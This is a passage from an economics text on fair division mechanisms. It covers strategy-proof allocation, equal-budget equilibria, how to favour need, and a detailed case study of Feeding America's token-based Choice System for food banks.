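A centre can also create scarcity deliberately to make truthful reporting safe. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, propose a strategy-proof alternative to equal-budget equilibrium called the Partial Allocation mechanism. It works for divisible goods when doubling a bundle doubles its utility:

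1. The centre finds the equal-budget equilibrium for the reported preferences, which maximises the product of the agents' utilities.
2. For each agent, it also finds the equilibrium that the other agents would reach if that agent were absent.
3. It gives each agent only a fraction of its bundle from the first equilibrium and discards the rest. The fraction is the product of the other agents' utilities when the agent is present, divided by that product when it is absent.

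In the example with agents A and B, B would get the whole supply and a utility of 1 if A were absent. With A present, B's equilibrium utility is 0.570, so A keeps 57 percent of its bundle. The same calculation applies to B, and each agent ends up with a utility of 0.325.

An agent's final utility equals its utility from the full bundle multiplied by the fraction it keeps. That utility is also the product of all the agents' utilities, divided by a number that the agent's report cannot affect. The centre maximises this product if the agent is truthful, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. When A understated its weight on x in the earlier example, its full bundle was worth 0.592 instead of 0.570. But B's utility fell to 0.531, so A would keep 53.1 percent of the better bundle and end up with 0.314.

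Cole and colleagues show that the discarded goods act like Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments in markets with money. In both cases, the centre cannot simply return what it collects without giving agents a new reason to misreport.

They prove that every agent gets at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its equilibrium utility. When one agent leaves, it loses 100 percent of its utility. At an equal-budget equilibrium, the percentage gains from any reallocation can't add up to more than the percentage losses, so the other agents' gains total at most 100 percent. The product of their utilities rises most if each gains the same percentage. With n agents, the product then rises by a factor of (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is less than e.

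This worst case occurs when agents are identical. Each keeps half of its bundle when there are two agents, 39 percent when there are ten, and close to 37 percent when there are many. This is especially wasteful because identical agents could divide everything equally. But if every agent wants a different good, nobody's presence harms anyone else, so the centre discards nothing.

Even A and B would do better with an equal split, which gives each a utility of 0.5 and is strategy-proof because it ignores their reports. The Partial Allocation mechanism does better when tastes differ more sharply. If ten agents each want a different good, it gives each agent all of the good they want, while an equal split gives them a tenth of it.

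A larger market does not solve the problem of waste. With ten agents like A and ten like B, each agent keeps only 38 percent of its bundle, and the centre discards the rest to prevent misreports that could gain an agent at most 0.024 percent under the ordinary equilibrium. Goods such as houses also pose a practical difficulty because, as *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* points out, the mechanism would leave agents sharing items with the designer, the government or the public.

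Cole and colleagues prove that no exactly truthful mechanism can guarantee each of n agents more than (n + 1)/2n of its equilibrium utility, even if agents value goods in proportion to quantity. That limit is 75 percent with two agents and approaches 50 percent as the number of agents grows.

These are worst-case limits, and waste can be much smaller when many agents compete for each good. Cole and colleagues propose a second mechanism for such cases, such as Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism gives each agent part of only one good. It raises the prices of over-demanded goods until it can match every agent to a good that offers that agent the most value per token. An agent with one token who is matched to a good priced at 20 tokens receives a twentieth of it. If every good's equilibrium price is at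 least 20 times an agent's budget, the mechanism is truthful and guarantees each agent at least 95 percent of its equilibrium utility.

### Cartels and low supply

A mechanism cannot undo a cartel by clearing the market. If four sellers with 80 units each agree to offer only 50, the price rises from $20 to $50 and each earns 56 percent more, just as a monopolist would. The result would be the same with 400 sellers if they all kept to the agreement. The centre would correctly find the price at which buyers want exactly what the cartel offers, but each seller would still be hiding 30 units.

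Each member would be tempted to cheat, because if one of the four sold all 80 of its units while the others offered 50 each, it would earn $3,400 instead of $2,500. But Borenstein and colleagues note that electricity companies deal with one another every day, which gives them opportunities to develop subtle ways of colluding. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* argues that California's generators withheld large amounts of capacity in 2000 and presents evidence that they coordinated. To prevent this, an authority has to inspect what sellers own, as the German cartel office did, or use advance sales to reduce their interest in a high price.

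The centre can also cause scarcity by setting the supply too low. Suppose it owns one unit of x but offers agents A and B only half of it. The price of x doubles to 2, and both agents still spend all their tokens. A's utility falls from 0.570 to 0.339 and B's from 0.570 to 0.479. The market clears and the allocation is Pareto optimal for the goods on offer, but both agents would be better off if the centre released the rest.

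A high price for x can at least alert the centre to the problem, because it shows that agents would give up a lot of other goods to get more of x. It does not show whether more x exists or what it would cost to provide. A university may see that a course has a high token price but have no larger room or second teacher. Supply can also respond to the mechanism, as when donations to American food banks rose after the food banks began using token prices.

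## Whether those with the greatest need are favoured

An equal-budget equilibrium favours relative but not absolute need. Each agent gets more of the goods it values most relative to other goods, but an agent that would benefit ten times as much from everything still has the same budget. When people pay with ordinary money, the equilibrium favours those willing to pay the most, who may have greater needs or may simply be richer. To favour absolute need, a centre has to give larger budgets to agents it can identify as needy, or use a mechanism other than competitive equilibrium.

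### Need and the ability to pay

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, compares two ways of dividing a fixed supply of one good. The first sells it at the market-clearing price, and the second gives everyone an equal ration. In his model, a person facing a price of p buys

a − bλp + e

units of the good. The number e measures the person's need, and λ measures how much an extra dollar is worth to them, which is more for poorer people. The numbers a and b are the same for everyone. Across the population, e averages 0 and λ averages 1, and need is unrelated to income.

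Weitzman defines the ideal allocation as what people would buy at a market-clearing price if they all had the same income. Each person would then get the average amount plus e. He measures how badly a method serves need by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal:

1. With equal rations, each person's gap is e, so the loss is the variance of need, V(e).
2. With a market-clearing price, each person's gap is bp(1 − λ), so the loss is b²p²V(λ), which depends on how unequal incomes are.

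Prices therefore match goods to need better when needs vary widely and incomes are fairly equal, while rations do better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. Suppose there are ten units per person, a is 20 and b is 1, so the clearing price is 10. Half of the people need four units more than average and half need four fewer. Half of each group is richer and half is poorer. With mild inequality, λ is 0.8 for the richer people and 1.2 for the poorer ones. With severe inequality, it is 0.5 and 1.5.

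| Person | Ideal | Equal ration | Price, mild inequality | Price, severe inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 14 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Poorer, high need | 14 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Richer, low need | 6 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Poorer, low need | 6 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 16 | 4 | 25 |

With severe inequality, richer people with low need get more than poorer people with high need.

Nobody can observe λ directly, so Weitzman also states the condition in terms of purchases. Prices do better if more than half of the variance in purchases remains among people with the same income. That share is 80 percent in the mild case and 39 percent in the severe one. This version of the condition assumes that need is unrelated to income. If poorer people tend to need more of the good, this version can make prices look better than they are.

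The model leaves out the money buyers pay, and Weitzman warns that who receives it may be the most important consideration. He also distinguishes meeting need from making people better off. If people can sell their ration tickets, each sale benefits both buyer and seller, but a poor person may sell to someone richer who needs the good less.

### Equal budgets and relative need

If λ were the same for everyone, prices would produce Weitzman's ideal allocation. Equal token budgets remove differences in income, but they do not make λ equal, because λ in a token market is the value of an extra token to an agent. That value depends on how much the agent needs the goods tokens buy.

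In the example with agents A and B, A gets three quarters of x and B gets three quarters of y, so each gets the larger share of the good it needs relatively more.

Now suppose A needs everything ten times as much, so its utility is 10 · x^0.75 · y^0.25. An extra token would be worth ten times as much to A, but its choices do not change, so both prices stay at 1 and A gets the same bundle as before.

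The equilibrium gives A a utility of 5.70 and B a utility of 0.57. If we can compare the two agents' utilities, the total is 6.27, well short of the maximum of 10, which a centre would reach by giving A the whole supply.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

The Eisenberg–Gale program shows why scale has no effect. It chooses the allocation that maximises

Σ b_i log u_i(x_i),

where b_i is agent i's budget and u_i(x_i) is the utility of its bundle. Multiplying A's utility by ten adds log 10 to this sum whatever the allocation, so the same allocation still maximises it. Because the program uses logarithms, a 1 percent gain counts equally for any two agents with the same budget, however much each of them needs the goods.

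The program finds a competitive equilibrium when goods are divisible, budgets are fixed, doubling a bundle doubles its utility, and a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

1. Let p_j be the rate at which the maximum would rise with slightly more of good j, and let m_ij be the extra utility that agent i gets per additional unit of j. At the maximum, b_i · m_ij / u_i equals p_j for every good the agent holds, and is no greater than p_j for any other good. Otherwise, the centre could raise the sum by moving a little of the good.
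2. Every good the agent holds therefore gives it the same extra utility per token, and no other good gives more. The agent cannot find a better bundle at the same cost.
3. The cost of the bundle is b_i/u_i times the sum of m_ij multiplied by the quantity of each good. If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, that sum equals u_i, so the agent spends exactly b_i.
4. A good that is left over has a price of zero, because more of it would not raise the maximum.

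Under the doubling assumption, the centre must also convert each reported utility function to a form in which doubling a bundle doubles its utility. If A's function were squared, A would rank all bundles as before, but its logarithm would double, which would have the same effect on the program as doubling A's budget. The centre cannot make this conversion for someone who wants only one room, so the program does not generally find equilibria in Hylland and Zeckhauser's setting.

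An equilibrium can also maximise a weighted sum of utilities, even in pseudo-markets where each person gets one item. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2023), in *Balanced equilibrium in pseudo-markets with endowments*, weight each agent's utility by the inverse of the value of extra income to that agent. In the two-agent example, the equilibrium treats both agents alike only because A's weight falls to a tenth when its utility rises tenfold, even though A then has more to gain.

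### Larger budgets for greater need

A centre that knows A is in greater need can give it more tokens. If A has two tokens and B has one, the price of x is 1.75 and the price of y is 1.25. A gets 0.857 units of x and 0.40 of y, and B gets the rest. In the original units, A's utility rises from 0.570 to 0.708, while B's falls from 0.570 to 0.419. Doubling A's budget raises its utility by only 24 percent because A's extra spending pushes prices up and A already had much of what it wanted.

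Under the conditions of the second welfare theorem, suitable budgets can support any Pareto optimal allocation, but to favour those in greater need, the centre has to find out who they are. If it asked, everyone could claim to be in greater need, so it has to rely on something it can check, such as income, disability or the number of people an organisation serves, as American food banks do.

Echenique, Miralles and Zhang suggest that a school district could instead give each child an initial chance of admission to particular schools. A low-income family, for example, might start with a chance of a place at a high-quality school. The child's budget is then

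α + (1 − α) × the market value of the initial chances,

where the district chooses α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and one child's initial chances are worth 1.6 tokens, that child's budget is 1.3. A child whose chances are worth 0.4 tokens has a budget of 0.7. The second child may envy the first, but only because the first started with something more valuable. If α is zero, an equilibrium may not exist, as in Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of people trading shares of the places. Echenique, Miralles and Zhang prove that one always exists when α is above zero.

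Larger budgets are still an imprecise way to help a group. In *Targeting Without Transfers*, Filip Tokarski studies how to maximise total utility when the centre can observe each agent's group. He finds that giving groups different budgets at common prices is not, in general, the best method. Suppose each agent has one token, which buys either two units of x or one of y. Doubling a group's budget lets its members choose between four units of x and two of y. If the group's extra need is mainly for y, the centre would do better to offer its members more y but no more x, which common prices do not allow.

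Maximising the total can also exclude whole groups. In Tokarski's model, the best plan gives each group either some of every good or nothing. A group gets nothing if, for every good, the average member of some other group values it more than do even the neediest members of the first group whom the centre could identify from their relative preferences.

### Need that changes over time

A centre can treat the same resource on different dates as different goods. In the example with A and B, let x be use of a machine today and y be use of it tomorrow. A needs the machine more urgently today, and B needs it more urgently tomorrow. If each has one token to spend over both days, A spends 0.75 today and saves 0.25, while B does the reverse, and each gets a utility of 0.570. If each instead received half a token per day that expired at night, both would spend all of it and share the machine equally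 each day, with a utility of 0.5.

Saving tokens thus lets an agent spend more on the days when its need for the machine is more urgent. Saving does not help an agent that always needs the machine more than others do. If A's utility from both days rose tenfold, A would still have only one token to divide between them.

People rarely know all their future needs in advance, so a centre may not be able to sell every date at once. Karma economies allocate a resource repeatedly, letting people bid with tokens called karma and keep what they do not spend. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives the example of three drivers who meet in pairs and bid for priority. Each driver is in a hurry at one of their two meetings and bids 6 there, but only between 1 and 3 at the other, so each gets priority when it matters most.

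*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that karma is valuable because people must ration it to cover future needs. Rationing also makes their behaviour hard to predict, because a person's best bid today depends on how urgent their needs may be later and on how everyone else will bid. An analyst therefore has to study a repeated game instead of a single equilibrium of supply and demand.

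In the version described by *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), the centre returns all payments to the users after each round, in proportion to their access rights. If three users with rights in the ratio 2:1:1 pay 12 tokens in total, they get back 6, 3 and 3. The average number of tokens stays constant, so the procedure can continue indefinitely. Someone with an urgent need can spend more than they receive, but only for a while. Someone with a permanently greater need can therefore be favoured only through larger access rights, just as they would be through a larger budget in a one-time market.

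### What reports can reveal about need

Tokarski concludes that when the centre cannot observe need, no truthful mechanism can meaningfully distinguish agents with the same relative values unless they can pay with their own money. Suppose one agent values x at 1 per unit and y at 2, while another values them at 10 and 20. Both rank all bundles and lotteries in the same way. If a truthful mechanism gave them different bundles, neither could prefer the other's bundle, so both would have to like the two equally. If they could pay, the second agent could show its greater need by giving up more money, which it values outside the mechanism.

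Relative values can still be a clue to absolute need. Tokarski cites research by Cook and colleagues (2023), who found that lower-income households were more willing to accept a less preferred affordable home for a better chance of getting one. For specialised schools, by contrast, greater need may go with stronger preferences. A family with an unusually strong preference for a dual-language programme may have a child who would especially benefit from it.

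Tokarski's model has a very large number of agents, each of whom values goods in proportion to quantity. Each agent therefore spends their whole budget on the good that gives them the most value per token. This makes an equal-budget equilibrium equivalent to a menu from which each agent picks one good in a fixed amount. For instance, if each agent has one token and a good costs half a token per unit, one option is two units of that good. A lottery that each person may enter for only one kind of good has the same result.

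This menu is the only mechanism in the model that is both truthful and Pareto optimal:

1. A Pareto optimal mechanism uses the whole supply, since any leftovers could benefit someone.
2. It gives almost nobody a mixture of goods. If agents with different relative values held mixtures, they could gain by trading until each held more of the good it valued relatively more.
3. Everyone who gets a particular good must get the same amount of it, because otherwise those with less would copy the reports of those with more.
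4. Only one set of amounts uses up the supply of every good when agents choose freely among them.

A truthful mechanism that does more for absolute need must therefore sacrifice Pareto optimality.

### Offering a bundle to flexible agents

Suppose there are 100 agents and 100 units each of x and y. Half of the agents are flexible and value their favourite good at 10 per unit and the other at 9. The rest are selective and value their favourite at 4 and the other at 0. Within each group, half prefer x and half prefer y.

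In an equal-budget equilibrium, every agent gets two units of its favourite good. The centre could instead let each agent choose between 1.6 units of one good and a bundle of 1.2 units of both. Flexible agents would choose the bundle and selective agents the single good.

| | Equal-budget equilibrium | Utility per agent | Menu with a bundle | Utility per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible agents | 2 units of favourite | 20 | 1.2 units of each good | 22.8 |
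| Selective agents | 2 units of favourite | 8 | 1.6 units of favourite | 6.4 |
| Total for all agents | | 1,400 | | 1,460 |

The bundle gives more goods to the agents who need them most, even though the centre does not know who they are. Selective agents do not claim the bundle, because half of it is worthless to them.

The result is not Pareto optimal. If flexible agents who prefer x swapped goods with those who prefer y, each would have 2.4 units of its favourite and a utility of 24. But if the centre allowed these swaps, it could no longer separate the two groups, because selective agents would also choose the bundle and trade away the half they did not want.

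This is worthwhile only if flexible agents are in much greater need than selective agents. If flexible agents valued the goods at 5 and 4.5, they would still value their favourite more than selective agents do, but the bundle would reduce the total from 900 to 890.

Tokarski shows that the equal-budget equilibrium maximises total utility when goods are symmetric and agents who value their favourite more also tend to be more selective. It is also optimal if each agent's values for the goods are independent and spread evenly over the same range. Selectivity is then unrelated to how much an agent values its favourite, so a bundle would create waste without reaching agents with greater need.

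The centre can reward flexible agents with bundles, but it has no similar way to reward selective ones, so equilibrium is often the best it can do, even if it wants to help selective agents more. With two kinds of goods, the best menu never needs more than one bundle alongside the two single-good options.

Tokarski proposes letting public housing applicants choose between waiting for a particular development and joining a shorter list on which they must accept any suitable home. The shorter list could help people whose need is hard to document, such as those in insecure informal housing. Some existing systems already reward flexibility to a degree. Tokyo's public housing lotteries make applicants choose one district, while Amsterdam's let them enter two draws a week, which gives an advantage to people who would accept more than one location.

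The model assumes that the value of a good to an agent does not depend on the agent's other goods. Tokarski acknowledges that strong complementarities could overturn the exact result, but he expects the broader reasoning to hold.

### When everyone wants the same thing first

Relative preferences can also concern quality or timing. In *Who Cares More?*, Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv (2021) study goods that everyone ranks in the same order but some people care about more intensely, such as earlier and later medical appointments. Suppose four people, two impatient and two patient, need appointments, and one early, two middle and one late appointment are available. Getting no appointment is worth 0, and the other utilities are as follows.

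| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Patient | 98 | 95 | 90 |

With budgets of 1, the market clears at prices of 2 for early appointments, 1 for middle ones and 0 for late ones. The impatient people each buy an even chance of an early or late appointment, worth 55 to them, and the patient people buy the middle appointments, worth 95 to them. Both groups do better than with an equal chance of each appointment, which would be worth 42.5 to the impatient and 94.5 to the patient. Ortoleva and colleagues prove that equal budgets always lead to this pattern, in which the most risk-averse people get middling quality and the least risk-averse get either the best or the worst.

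The market's total utility is 300, but a centre can raise it to 312.5. The centre gives each impatient person a 50 percent chance of an early appointment, a 45 percent chance of a middle one and a 5 percent chance of nothing. Each patient person gets a 55 percent chance of a middle appointment and a 45 percent chance of a late one. An impatient person's utility rises to 63.5, while a patient person's falls to 92.75.

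This plan leaves a tenth of the late appointment unused on average, although the impatient people would like it. If the centre gave it to them, patient people would pretend to be impatient, because the impatient people's option would then be worth 96.25 to them. Impatient people lose little when they are denied a late appointment, which is worth only 10 to them, but the denial makes their option much less attractive to patient people, who value a late appointment at 90. A mechanism designed to serve absolute need may therefore create some of the artificial scarcity that equilibrium avoids.

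Ortoleva and colleagues compare the market with the best truthful mechanism in a case where people differ only in how strongly they discount the future. The two give the same total utility only for exceptional discount rates. The market's shortfall is largest when the patient people are very patient, and it remains substantial even if the centre is not allowed to discard anything.

### Rationing when incomes are unequal

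Governments allocate many scarce public resources free or below the market-clearing price. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, point out that this sacrifices some of the goods' value but can make the outcome more equitable. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, find that competitive equilibrium is not always the best choice in a market with ordinary money. In their model, as in Weitzman's, people differ in how much they value a good and in how much an extra dollar is worth to them.

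If sellers are generally poorer than buyers, or the reverse, the best policy is to set the price buyers pay above the price sellers receive and give the proceeds to the poorer side in equal lump sums. If inequality among buyers or among sellers is large enough, controlling the price and rationing the good can be better.

Rationing helps when people's choices reveal who is poor. Suppose a city has 100 flats and 150 applicants. Fifty applicants are rich and would each pay up to $1,000. The other 100 are poor, and half of them would pay up to $400 each and half up to $300. At a market-clearing price of $400, the flats go to the rich applicants and the poor applicants willing to pay $400. The city could instead sell a guaranteed flat for $540, or a 50 percent chance to buy one for $100. The rich would choose the guarantee and the poor would choose the lottery. The table shows each applicant's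 average gain if the city divides its revenue equally among all 150.

| Applicant | Market price of $400 | Guarantee or lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | $867 | $673 |
| Poor, would pay $400 | $267 | $363 |
| Poor, would pay $300 | $267 | $313 |

Both groups of poor applicants gain, but the lottery gives 25 flats to people who would pay $300 instead of to people who would pay $400, which wastes $2,500 in value. Rationing is better overall if an extra dollar is worth at least 35 percent more to the poor applicants than to the rich ones.

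*Optimal Design for Redistributions among Endogenous Buyers and Sellers* (Kang and Zheng, 2022) studies a setting in which everyone has an equal share of a resource and can buy more or sell what they have. Under certain conditions, trading at a single price without rationing is optimal, even if the planner wants to favour some people over others. When rationing is necessary, the best plan needs at most three tiers: people who sell their whole share, people who buy as much as they are allowed, and people in between who get a fixed amount. Rationing helps people who would be nearly indifferent between buying and selling at the single price, so it is attractive when the planner gives them enough weight. Kang and Zheng suggest such a scheme for distributing Covid vaccines among people with the same medical priority.

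Many economists would leave prices alone and redistribute through income tax. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) explains that this is correct if people differ only in their ability to earn and their preferences satisfy a separability condition (the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem). But two people with the same earnings can have very different needs for housing or medical care. Redistributing income is also difficult in practice, and the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives this as one reason policymakers use measures such as rent control. A university or charity cannot levy taxes, so it can respond to need only through the budgets it assigns and the options it offers.

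## How food banks combined prices with need-based budgets

Since 2005, the charity Feeding America has used artificial money to divide donated food among regional food banks across the United States. Each food bank gets a budget based on poverty in its area and bids for the truckloads it wants. Studies find large gains over Feeding America's earlier queue. But the auctions give food banks a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them, so the system only approximates a competitive equilibrium.

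### The queue before 2005

Feeding America collects surplus food from manufacturers, distributors and shops for more than 200 food banks, most of which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Some donors choose which food bank receives their donation. Feeding America allocates the rest, which came to between 200 and 220 million pounds a year in the early 2000s.

*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) describes how Feeding America used to allocate food. It measured need by a "Goal Factor", based on an area's share of the country's population and of its poor people. It multiplied this by the total amount of food to get each food bank's "goal pounds", then offered the next load to the food bank furthest below its goal. For example, a food bank with a goal of 2 million pounds that had been offered 1.5 million would get the next offer before one with a goal of 1 million that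 had been offered 900,000.

The food bank had four to six hours to accept and had to pay for transport. A refused load still counted towards its total, unless the load was fresh produce. This discouraged refusals, which mattered because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly. Altmann notes in *Choice by Design* that Feeding America could offer a load to only about ten food banks before returning it to the donor.

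The queue distributed pounds by need. On average, a food bank with a 1 percent higher Goal Factor received 1.01 percent more food. But a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of peanut butter, and Feeding America knew little about the local donations that made up most of its members' supplies. In one notorious case, it offered potatoes to the Idaho Food Bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

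### How the Choice System works

A group of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and University of Chicago academics, including Canice Prendergast, spent more than a year designing a replacement. They decided against real money because budgets would then depend on fundraising, which may be hardest where need is greatest. Prendergast (2017), in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*, explains the result, called the Choice System:

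1. Feeding America gives each food bank tokens called shares in proportion to its Goal Factor. A revised formula gives a weight of 0.73 to people below the poverty line, 0.22 to those with incomes up to 185 percent of it, and 0.05 to everyone else. One person in the poorest group therefore counts as much as nearly 15 in the richest.
2. It posts about 50 truckloads a day online, at least two hours before bidding closes.
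3. Food banks submit sealed bids by noon or 4 pm on weekdays. The highest bidder gets the load and pays its own bid.
4. If a load is unattractive, food banks can bid as low as −2,000 shares, which means that the winner receives shares for taking it away. Produce was an exception, because there was so much of it that negative prices might have reduced everyone's balances overnight.
5. Food banks can save shares, although they receive no more once they hold 200,000. Those with below-median Goal Factors can also borrow shares without interest, and must use at least half of their later allocations to repay them.
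6. At midnight, Feeding America returns the shares spent that day to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors.
7. Each year it adjusts the total number of shares in line with the amount of food, so that past prices remain a useful guide to bidding.

Redistributing spent shares at midnight helped to win over sceptics. If one food bank pays 40,000 shares for a load, another with 0.5 percent of the total Goal Factor receives 200 of them that night. One director was delighted to learn that if Los Angeles paid a very high price for frozen chicken, the other food banks would get the shares it spent.

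Food banks can also auction their own surplus food, known as Maroon pounds, and keep the shares they earn, less a 10 percent tax. The group saw a surplus as a sign that a food bank had plenty from other sources. In principle, sellers have a reason to withhold food to raise its price, but these sales account for only about 5 percent of the supply.

### Equal budgets for each client

A food bank with twice the Goal Factor gets twice the shares, so the Choice System resembles a competitive equilibrium with equal budgets for each client, as measured by the Goal Factor, rather than for each food bank. Need determines the size of a food bank's budget, and the food bank spends it on what it lacks.

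Suppose two food banks have the same number of clients, and local donors give 60 tons of potatoes to the first and 20 to the second. Feeding America has another 80 tons to allocate. The old rule would give each food bank 40 tons, for totals of 100 and 60. With equal budgets, the first might buy only 20 tons and the second 60, so both end up with 80. If a ton of cereal costs as much as seven tons of potatoes, the first can spend the shares it saves on nearly three more tons of cereal than it would get in an equal split.

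Prendergast proves a general version of this result. If food banks are price takers and a few scarce foods, such as cereal, stay equally valuable no matter how much a food bank gets, equal shares per client lead to an efficient distribution of all the food, including food from local donors. Feeding America can therefore correct imbalances in the food supply without controlling all of it, as long as it has enough food to offset them or food banks sell some of their own.

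The share formula does not compensate the second food bank for having fewer local donors. That food bank gets more potatoes but takes less cereal in exchange. The design group considered adjusting budgets for local supplies but found no measure it trusted, since even a food bank near a large distributor might get little food from it. The shares therefore reflect absolute need only as far as the Goal Factor measures it.

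### Why food banks bid less than a load is worth

Prendergast wanted the winner to pay the second-highest bid, but the group preferred the clarity of "you pay what you bid". In any pay-as-bid auction, even a price taker can gain by bidding less than its true value.

This can send food to a food bank that values it less than another does. Suppose one food bank values a load at 10,000 shares but bids 6,000 because it expects little competition. Another values the load at 7,000 shares, bids 6,500, and wins.

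In Prendergast's model, underbidding does no harm because every food bank knows the going price of each food and bids that amount. Food banks then buy what they would in a competitive equilibrium, even though their bids do not reveal their values. The model is more plausible because the website shows past prices, the average food bank had won about 500 auctions by 2016, and a food bank that is outbid on a load of pasta can buy rice or wait for the next load.

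Few of the food banks compete for any one load. Altmann finds that from 2014 to 2017, a load attracted an average of 2.8 bidders, and a typical food bank bid on only about 2 percent of loads. Food banks also cannot make one bid depend on another, so a food bank that wants one load of cereal and bids on two may win both or neither. A centre that calculated an equilibrium from reported preferences would avoid that problem, but it would need detailed reports about stocks that change daily.

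### What food banks chose

Prices per pound soon varied widely between foods. In data on 64,570 auctions between 2005 and 2011, Prendergast finds that a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of produce. The price of produce was low because many food banks already had so much from other donors that another truckload would have added little, not because they thought vegetables were nearly worthless.

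Prendergast divides foods into cheaper and more expensive kinds, and calls food banks "food rich" if they bought more of the expensive kind than average and "food poor" if they bought less. The table shows what an average food bank in each group would take per year if both groups spent all their shares.

| | Cheaper foods (million pounds) | More expensive foods (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix, as under the old rule | 1.91 | 0.573 |
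| Food rich | 1.15 | 0.685 |
| Food poor | 2.30 | 0.514 |

Prendergast's definition of the groups determines the direction of the difference but not its size. On average, food banks gave up almost seven pounds of cheaper food for each extra pound of expensive food.

In practice, the food-rich group also left more of its shares unspent, perhaps because food banks pay for transport in real money. This lowered prices for everyone else. After accounting for this effect, Prendergast finds that food-poor banks received 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than under the equal mix, while food-rich banks received less of both.

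The link between need and the weight of food received became weaker. A food bank with a 10 percent higher Goal Factor now received only 4.3 percent more food by weight, because larger food banks bought more expensive items and saved more. These food banks still received shares in proportion to need and chose to use them differently, although the result looks like a failure to serve need by the old standard.

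It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from lasting differences between food banks and how much from temporary shortages. Prendergast's 2016 paper attributes over 80 percent of the gain to lasting differences, but the 2017 article concludes that much of it comes from temporary rebalancing. Food banks' purchases differed far more over two-month periods than in their long-run averages.

### The rise in supply

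The system handled 200–220 million pounds of food a year before the change and 350–370 million pounds a year between 2006 and 2011. In the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) puts the increase in donations at over 100 million pounds.

There are good reasons to think the Choice System caused some of this. Feeding America could accept loads it would once have refused, because it could now offer them to every food bank at once. It could also use prices to see which foods to ask donors for. The timing fits too. In its first seven months, the system handled 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in the same part of a normal year.

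However, there was no control group. Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, less than two months after the auctions began, and may have brought in extra donations, although it cannot easily explain why supply stayed high for years. Feeding America also opened the system to some food rescue organisations that had not received food this way before.

The food in the system increased by 100 million pounds, but the amount poor people received probably increased by less. About 12 million pounds a year were Maroon pounds, which food banks already had, and Prendergast accepts that some of the other food would have reached charities anyway.

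### How much better the food was used

Prendergast's estimates of the gain from reallocating food changed considerably between versions of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*. The September draft (Prendergast 2016) estimates that reallocation was worth an extra 45 to 170 million pounds of food a year, and the November draft raises this to about 260 million. The published version finds that reallocation increased the food's value by 21 percent, or $115 million a year, and that sourcing food closer to home saved another $16 million.

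The gain is uncertain partly because nobody observed what food banks received from other sources. The November estimate assumes that a tenth of their food came through the Choice System. If the share were a twentieth, the gain would fall to 135 million pounds, and if it were a fifth, it would rise to 355 million.

Altmann uses richer data, covering 26,617 auctions from January 2014 to October 2017 and including losing bids. The method has four main steps:

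1. Altmann estimates how a food bank's chance of winning rises with its bid.
2. This shows how far the food bank is likely to have bid below its true value. In a simple auction, if a bid of 3,000 shares has a 50 percent chance of winning and each extra 100 shares would add 5 percentage points, the bid is optimal for a load worth 4,000.
3. Changes in bidding reveal unseen stocks. After winning a load, a food bank is about 35 percent less likely to bid on the same type of food over the following days. If it stays away for a long time, it probably gets that food from local donors too.
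4. Altmann then simulates how the same food banks would have fared under other methods.

The table expresses each method's value as the amount of food that would be worth the same if allocated through the Choice System. Zero corresponds to Feeding America allocating nothing, and food banks with higher Goal Factors get more weight.

| Method | Value (tons a day) | Food accepted (tons a day) |
|---|---|---|
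| Choice System | 320 | 300 |
| Old queue | 215 | 227 |
| Queue with no limit on offers | 232 | 303 |
| Auctions held one load at a time | 270 | 295 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 |
| Random allocation with almost no right to refuse | −383 | 320 |

The Choice System's 320 tons exceed the old queue's 215 by 105 tons. Altmann reports this gain as 32.7 percent, dividing by the Choice System's total, but it is about 49 percent of the queue's total. Food banks were roughly three times as likely to accept a load under the queue, because they did not know when they would next be offered something they needed. Random allocation does worse than allocating nothing, because food banks have to store food they cannot use.

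Of the 105 tons, 17 come from offering each load to every food bank, 38 from letting food banks show how much they want it, and 50 from allocating many loads at once. The last two figures are imprecise, ranging from 4 to 66 tons and from 16 to 83 tons. Still, much of the benefit may come from seeing the whole day's food before choosing, which may not require prices. Altmann could not simulate a method that allocates loads together without bids, or one with payments that make truthful bidding safe, so the study does not show that pay-as-bid auctions are the best choice.

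### Whether small food banks lost out

Many directors feared that a market would favour large food banks with more staff. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan, told Prendergast: "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The design group responded with several safeguards:

- Sealed bids prevented large food banks from assigning someone to outbid others at the last minute.
- Small food banks could bid jointly and split a truckload.
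- Credit let them buy loads that cost more than their balance.
- They could ask Feeding America to bid for them.
- A committee of directors could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to half for three years if the formula missed some hardship.

Food banks practised on a trial version for three months, then voted for the change by a large majority. Prendergast reports that credit financed about 11 percent of winning bids from 2008 to 2011, mostly for expensive foods. Joint bids won less than 2 percent of auctions, though they accounted for half of the wins of five food banks. Directors let Feeding America bid for them only when they were on holiday. Nobody had ever appealed to the committee. Arnold came to use the system enthusiastically and concentrated on cheap food.

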